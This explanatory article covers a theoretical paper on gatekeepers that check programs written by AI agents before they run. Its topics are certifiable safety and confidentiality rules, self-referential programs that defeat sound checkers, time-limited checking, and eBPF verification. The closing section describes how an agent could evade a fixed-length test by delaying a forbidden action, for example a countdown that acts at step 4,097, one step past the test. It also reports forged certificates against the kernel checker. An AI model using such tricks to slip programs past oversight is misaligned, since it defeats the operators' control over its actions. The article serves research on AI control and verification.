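AI agents often write short programs as part of a task, such as sorting a customer's files. A *gatekeeper*, which may be a person or another program, decides whether to let each program run. The gatekeeper is better placed than someone testing a language model, because every instruction in the code has an exact meaning and the program stays the same after approval. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Tomás Pérez-Acle of the Universidad San Sebastián in Chile worked out what a gatekeeper can achieve with unlimited time if every verdict needs a certificate. Unlike Ray's gates, which judge one action at a time, this gatekeeper judges the whole program before it runs.

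### Three rules

In Pérez-Acle's model a program can do three visible things. It can publish a value, return an answer and stop, or perform one forbidden action. He considers three rules separately:

- *Safety*: the program never performs the forbidden action when it runs on input 0.
- *Confidentiality*: the program receives a secret, either 0 or 1, and publishes the same values in the same order whichever it receives.
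- *Response*: the program eventually answers every input.

An observer sees the order of the published values but not their timing, and can't tell a program that has stopped without answering from one that is still running.

Requiring certificates is the same as requiring that a property be confirmable. If a property has certificates, a machine can confirm it by searching all finite texts for one. Conversely, if an algorithm can confirm a property, the number of steps it takes to accept is a certificate, because anyone can rerun it for that many steps.

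The safety rule is refutable but not confirmable. The proof uses the construction of Alfonseca and colleagues, replacing harm with the forbidden action.

Pérez-Acle writes that no rulebook can certify that the Goldbach program never sounds its alarm, the forbidden action here, unless someone proves the conjecture. That is too strong, because a rulebook that lists the program as certified is sound if the conjecture is true, even if nobody has proved it.

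### Leaks that nobody can confirm

Confidentiality is harder, because for this rule neither compliance nor violation is confirmable. Two programs show why.

```
K, with secret h:
    run program e on input e
    if it stops: publish h

L, with secret h:
    if h = 0: publish 0
    if h = 1: run program e on input e
              if it stops: publish 0
```

K publishes the secret if program e stops on input e. Otherwise, K publishes nothing for either secret and so complies with the rule. An algorithm that confirmed compliance would therefore confirm that e never stops on e.

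L, by contrast, leaks if program e never stops, because it publishes a 0 for one secret and nothing for the other. If e stops, L publishes a single 0 for either secret and obeys the rule. So an algorithm that could confirm leaks could also confirm that a program never stops.

If a program's first published value is 5 for one secret and 8 for the other, two short runs prove that it leaks. A program can also leak by publishing a value for one secret and never publishing one for the other. We can't confirm this kind of leak by waiting, because the missing value may still come.

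Whether violations can be confirmed depends on what the observer can see. If the observer also has a clock, we can run the program with both secrets side by side and compare the runs after every step. Any leak shows up as a difference at some step, so violations can be confirmed, as they can for safety. But the rule is then stricter, because a program that publishes the same values at different speeds breaks it. Pérez-Acle notes that changing the observer changes how hard the rule is.

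The response rule requires the program to stop on every input with a valid answer. As with the rule "stops on every input", neither compliance nor violation is confirmable.

Confidentiality is at least as hard as response. From any program p we can build a new program that publishes zeros forever when its secret is 0. When its secret is 1, it runs p on inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and publishes a zero after each answer. If p answers inputs 0, 1 and 2 but not 3, the run with secret 1 publishes exactly three zeros. So the new program keeps its secret only if p answers every input. Both rules are Π2, so we could not decide them even with a box that settles every halting question, although we could decide safety with one.

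### Rules about what a program does

Pérez-Acle also proves a version of the Rice–Shapiro theorem for visible actions. He replaces the finite table of inputs and outputs with a finite record that lists, for finitely many inputs, the first few visible actions in order. A property of visible behaviour is confirmable exactly when there is a computable list of these records such that a program has the property if and only if its behaviour begins as one of them describes.

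The proof follows the classical one, but it must also handle visible actions, which a program can't take back. Suppose program q does everything p does, in the same order, and then more. We want a program that behaves like p if e never stops on e and like q if it does. It starts by copying p. If e stops after p has published three values, the program runs q from the beginning, hides q's first three actions, and lets the rest appear, so its visible actions are exactly those of q.

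The finite-table condition needs a similar change. A program may now publish forever on a single input, so the construction has to cut off each run as well as the list of inputs. Before its kth step on input n, the constructed program checks whether e stops on input e within max(n, k) steps, and if so it takes no further action. If e stops after m steps, the constructed program takes no action on inputs from m upwards and at most the actions of its first m steps on smaller inputs, so its visible behaviour fits in a finite record.

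Pérez-Acle concludes from the theorem that anyone who wants certificates of compliance should phrase the requirement as something the program visibly does, rather than something it never does or always eventually does. His examples include "publishes a signed attestation before acting" and "calls the audit hook on input 0", where the audit hook is a function that reports to an auditor. One run is enough to establish either, and nothing the program does later can undo it.

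The rule applies only if the requirement covers finitely many inputs and the program must take a visible action to satisfy it. "Calls the audit hook on every input" is no more confirmable than "stops on every input". "Never writes a file without logging it first" is a prohibition that a program can satisfy by doing nothing, so it is not confirmable. "Logs first, then writes a file" is confirmable because the program must do both to satisfy it.

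A program can also publish an attestation and then delete the customer's files. The certificate proves that the program published the attestation, which is useful only if the action itself gives some protection. The operating system OpenBSD has a function that does, called pledge. A program calls it to declare the kinds of operation it will use from then on, and the system terminates the program if it tries anything else. A single run can confirm that a program makes this declaration on a given input, and the system then enforces it.

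### A program that searches for its own clearance

Any sound checker misses infinitely many safe programs, as the theorem about sound proof systems showed. Pérez-Acle adds a bound on how long the shortest missed program can be. Given a checker for the safety rule, he writes this program, which refers to its own text:

```
S, on input 0:
    for c = 0, 1, 2, …:
        if the checker accepts text number c
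            as a certificate that S is safe:
                perform the forbidden action
```

If a certificate for S existed, S would find it and perform the forbidden action, so the checker would have cleared an unsafe program. A sound checker therefore has no certificate for S. S searches forever and does nothing else, so it is safe, but the checker cannot clear it.

S consists of the checker's code plus a fixed amount of extra text. A sound checker of n bits therefore fails to clear some safe program whose length is n bits plus a constant. It may also fail to clear shorter safe programs, which the bound does not cover. The Goldbach program is only a few lines long, and no checker known to be sound clears it.

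Pérez-Acle built S for each of four simple checkers. One clears a program if its text doesn't contain the forbidden operation, and another clears it if it stops within 1,000 steps without performing that operation. The checkers were 64 to 409 characters long, and each S was 938 to 949 characters longer than its checker. No checker cleared its own S, and no S performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps. Refusing S does no harm, because a program that does nothing is easy to replace.

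He gives similar programs for the other rules. The one for response doesn't work as printed. It is supposed to search for a certificate that it answers every input, loop forever if it finds one, and otherwise answer 0. But if there is no such certificate, the search never ends and the program never answers. The argument works if the program tries only the first n certificates on input n.

### What a time limit costs

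These results assume that the agent can write any program, that its programs can run for any length of time, that the rule concerns visible behaviour, and that a machine must be able to check the evidence for each verdict. Operators usually set a time limit. If a program may run for at most T steps, all three rules become decidable (for response, we also have to limit the number of inputs), because the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps and see what happens.

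We might hope to get the answer faster by reading the code. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can do much better than running the program, using another self-referring program:

```
R, on input 0, with time limit T:
    run the checker on R and T
    if it answers "permitted": perform the forbidden action
    otherwise: stop
```

If the checker finishes early enough for R to act before step T, its answer is wrong, because R breaks the rule when the answer is "permitted" and keeps it when the answer is "forbidden". So a checker that is always right must take so long that R runs out of time. Running the checker inside R slows it by a constant factor c, so the checker needs at least about T/c steps. The only part of R that grows with T is the number T itself, and writing down a limit of a trillion steps takes 40 bits. A very short program can therefore make the checker run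 for an enormous number of steps.

Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program for all T steps was right every time and needed T + 1 steps. The other seven were wrong about their own version of R at every limit. They included one that simulated T/2 steps, one that searched the code for the forbidden operation and one that always answered no. Even a checker that flipped a coin was always wrong, presumably because the experiments used a fixed random seed and R could reproduce the flip. If R had been unable to reproduce the flip, that checker would have been right half the time.

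In the worst case, an advance check that is always correct takes about as long as running the program in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden action. Running the program there also gets its work done. Static analysis can be faster because it sometimes gives no verdict. The worst case doesn't limit a checker's average speed, and most programs are nothing like R.

The same argument applies to memory. A checker that is always right about programs with m bits of memory must itself have more than roughly m bits, so no checker on a laptop can be right about every program that fits on the laptop.

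Pérez-Acle leaves open whether certificates could still be short where finding them is slow, as they are for violations in neural networks. If every program had a short, quickly checkable certificate that it keeps or breaks its time-limited rule, every problem solvable in exponential time would be in NP, which most complexity theorists doubt but nobody has ruled out.

### Lists that are good enough

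A gatekeeper doesn't have to recognise every safe program. For example, a company may just need its agent to run reports built from a few approved templates. Pérez-Acle asks for a list that contains every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse. The list may include or omit any other safe program. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet these requirements exactly when a decidable list of this kind exists. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, a confirmable list is enough.

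The proof takes a few lines, because the programs that a gatekeeper admits are themselves such a list. The theorem is still useful because it turns attention to which programs we need to admit, though if we need to admit all the safe ones, the original problem remains.

Simple lists can leave out many safe programs. Pérez-Acle examined every machine with three, four or five states in a small family where exact answers are possible. The list of machines containing no forbidden operation included 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. The safe machines it left out contain a forbidden operation but never reach it.

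The Linux kernel has used a more refined list for years. *eBPF* is a Linux feature that lets users load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. A static analyser, the verifier, first checks that a program stops on every input and stays within its permitted memory. It rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example that stores two records in an 800-byte buffer. The first record has length u, which can be anything from 0 to 800. The second starts at position u and has at most 800 − u bytes, so it can't go past the end.

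The verifier tracks a range for each number separately, so it loses the connection between them. It calculates that the second record starts between bytes 0 and 800 and is between 0 and 800 bytes long. By that calculation the record might end at byte 1,600, so the verifier rejects the program.

Programmers work around this by rewriting their code. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 such changes, and the original program was safe in every case. The verifier also limits the number of instructions and branches, and a program refused for exceeding these limits may still be safe. Many programs pass only if the compiler optimises them in a particular way.

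Proof-carrying code is a way to extend the list. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, tried it on network packet filters written by hand in machine-level code. Each filter's proof needed only one check, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran without further checks. Generating the proofs was the main difficulty, but Necula and Lee could automate it completely for these filters, which had no loops.

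Linux developers have a version of this for eBPF. Sun (2025), in *bpf*, proposed a scheme in which the verifier pauses when it can't establish that a step is safe and records the condition it needs. A solver of more than 500,000 lines, running outside the kernel, searches for a proof, and a checker of about 5,000 lines inside the kernel examines it. With this addition, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected. The proof in the buffer example has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes.

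When Cai and colleagues formalised this small checker, they found 13 bugs, including proof steps for which it accepted the stated conclusion without checking it. They could forge certificates that would make the kernel accept unsafe programs. Their replacement, Keel, comes with a Lean proof that it accepts a certificate only if the unsafe condition is impossible. It was also 1.3 times faster. We still have to trust the C compiler, the formal description of how the kernel behaves, and the part of the verifier that writes down the condition.

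The cryptocurrency network Ethereum limits running time instead. Every instruction in a transaction uses up some of a prepaid allowance called *gas*, and the transaction fails if the gas runs out. So every transaction ends, and we can find out what it will do by running it for at most as many steps as its gas allows.

### 2.2 million random programs

To see how often ordinary programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 200,000 random programs at each of eleven lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions, for a simple machine with three memory cells. A test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and cleared it if it hadn't taken the forbidden action by then. About 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. The test missed more of these as the programs got longer, and the table gives the results for programs of 24 instructions.

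| Length of test | Unsafe programs missed |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% |
| 16 steps | 2.9% |
| 32 steps | 0.2% |

At 64 steps, the test missed two programs of any length, and from 128 steps onwards it missed none. Unsafe programs usually had their first violation early, with the median between step 2 and step 6 at every length.

These rates may be too favourable. To decide whether a program was safe, Pérez-Acle relied on evidence such as the program stopping, returning to an earlier state, or not containing the forbidden operation. He left out programs whose status he couldn't settle, and a program that misbehaves only after a very long time is more likely to be among them.

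The confidentiality test also stopped clearing leaky programs from 128 steps onwards, but it kept refusing some programs that obey the rule. From 64 steps onwards, it refused between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length, and running it for longer didn't help. At 4,096 steps it wrongly refused 5,434 programs, each of which publishes the same endless sequence for both secrets, but at different speeds.

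Suppose a program publishes a zero every two steps if the secret is 0 and every three steps if it is 1. After 1,000 steps, one run has published about 500 zeros and the other about 333. Running the test longer doesn't remove this difference in length, although the complete sequences are the same. We could compare only the part that both runs have reached, but then the test would also clear L, which may publish a 0 for one secret and nothing for the other. Anyone who timed the output could work out the secret, so in practice it may be right to refuse programs whose speed depends on it.

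### Programs an agent would write

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial, not typical". His results support this for tiny programs that nobody designed, but they are weak evidence about an agent's code. That code is usually much longer than 24 instructions, and a test of fixed length misses a larger share of violations as programs get longer. Real programs also wait, count and check dates, and they may misbehave only on unusual inputs, while the experiment's safety rule covered only input 0.

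An agent could easily write a program to get past the test. One of Pérez-Acle's examples counts down from a number d and then performs the forbidden action at step 2d + 3. With d = 2,047, the action comes at step 4,097, one step after his longest test ends. Random generation almost never produces such a program, but any programmer could write one in a minute.

As of 5 December 2026, nobody seems to have published a reply to the paper or run the same tests on programs that agents actually wrote. A study of those programs would have to separate agents trying to get something past the gatekeeper from agents trying to satisfy it. Agents trying to satisfy it can rewrite a refused program until the gatekeeper accepts it, as eBPF programmers already do by hand.
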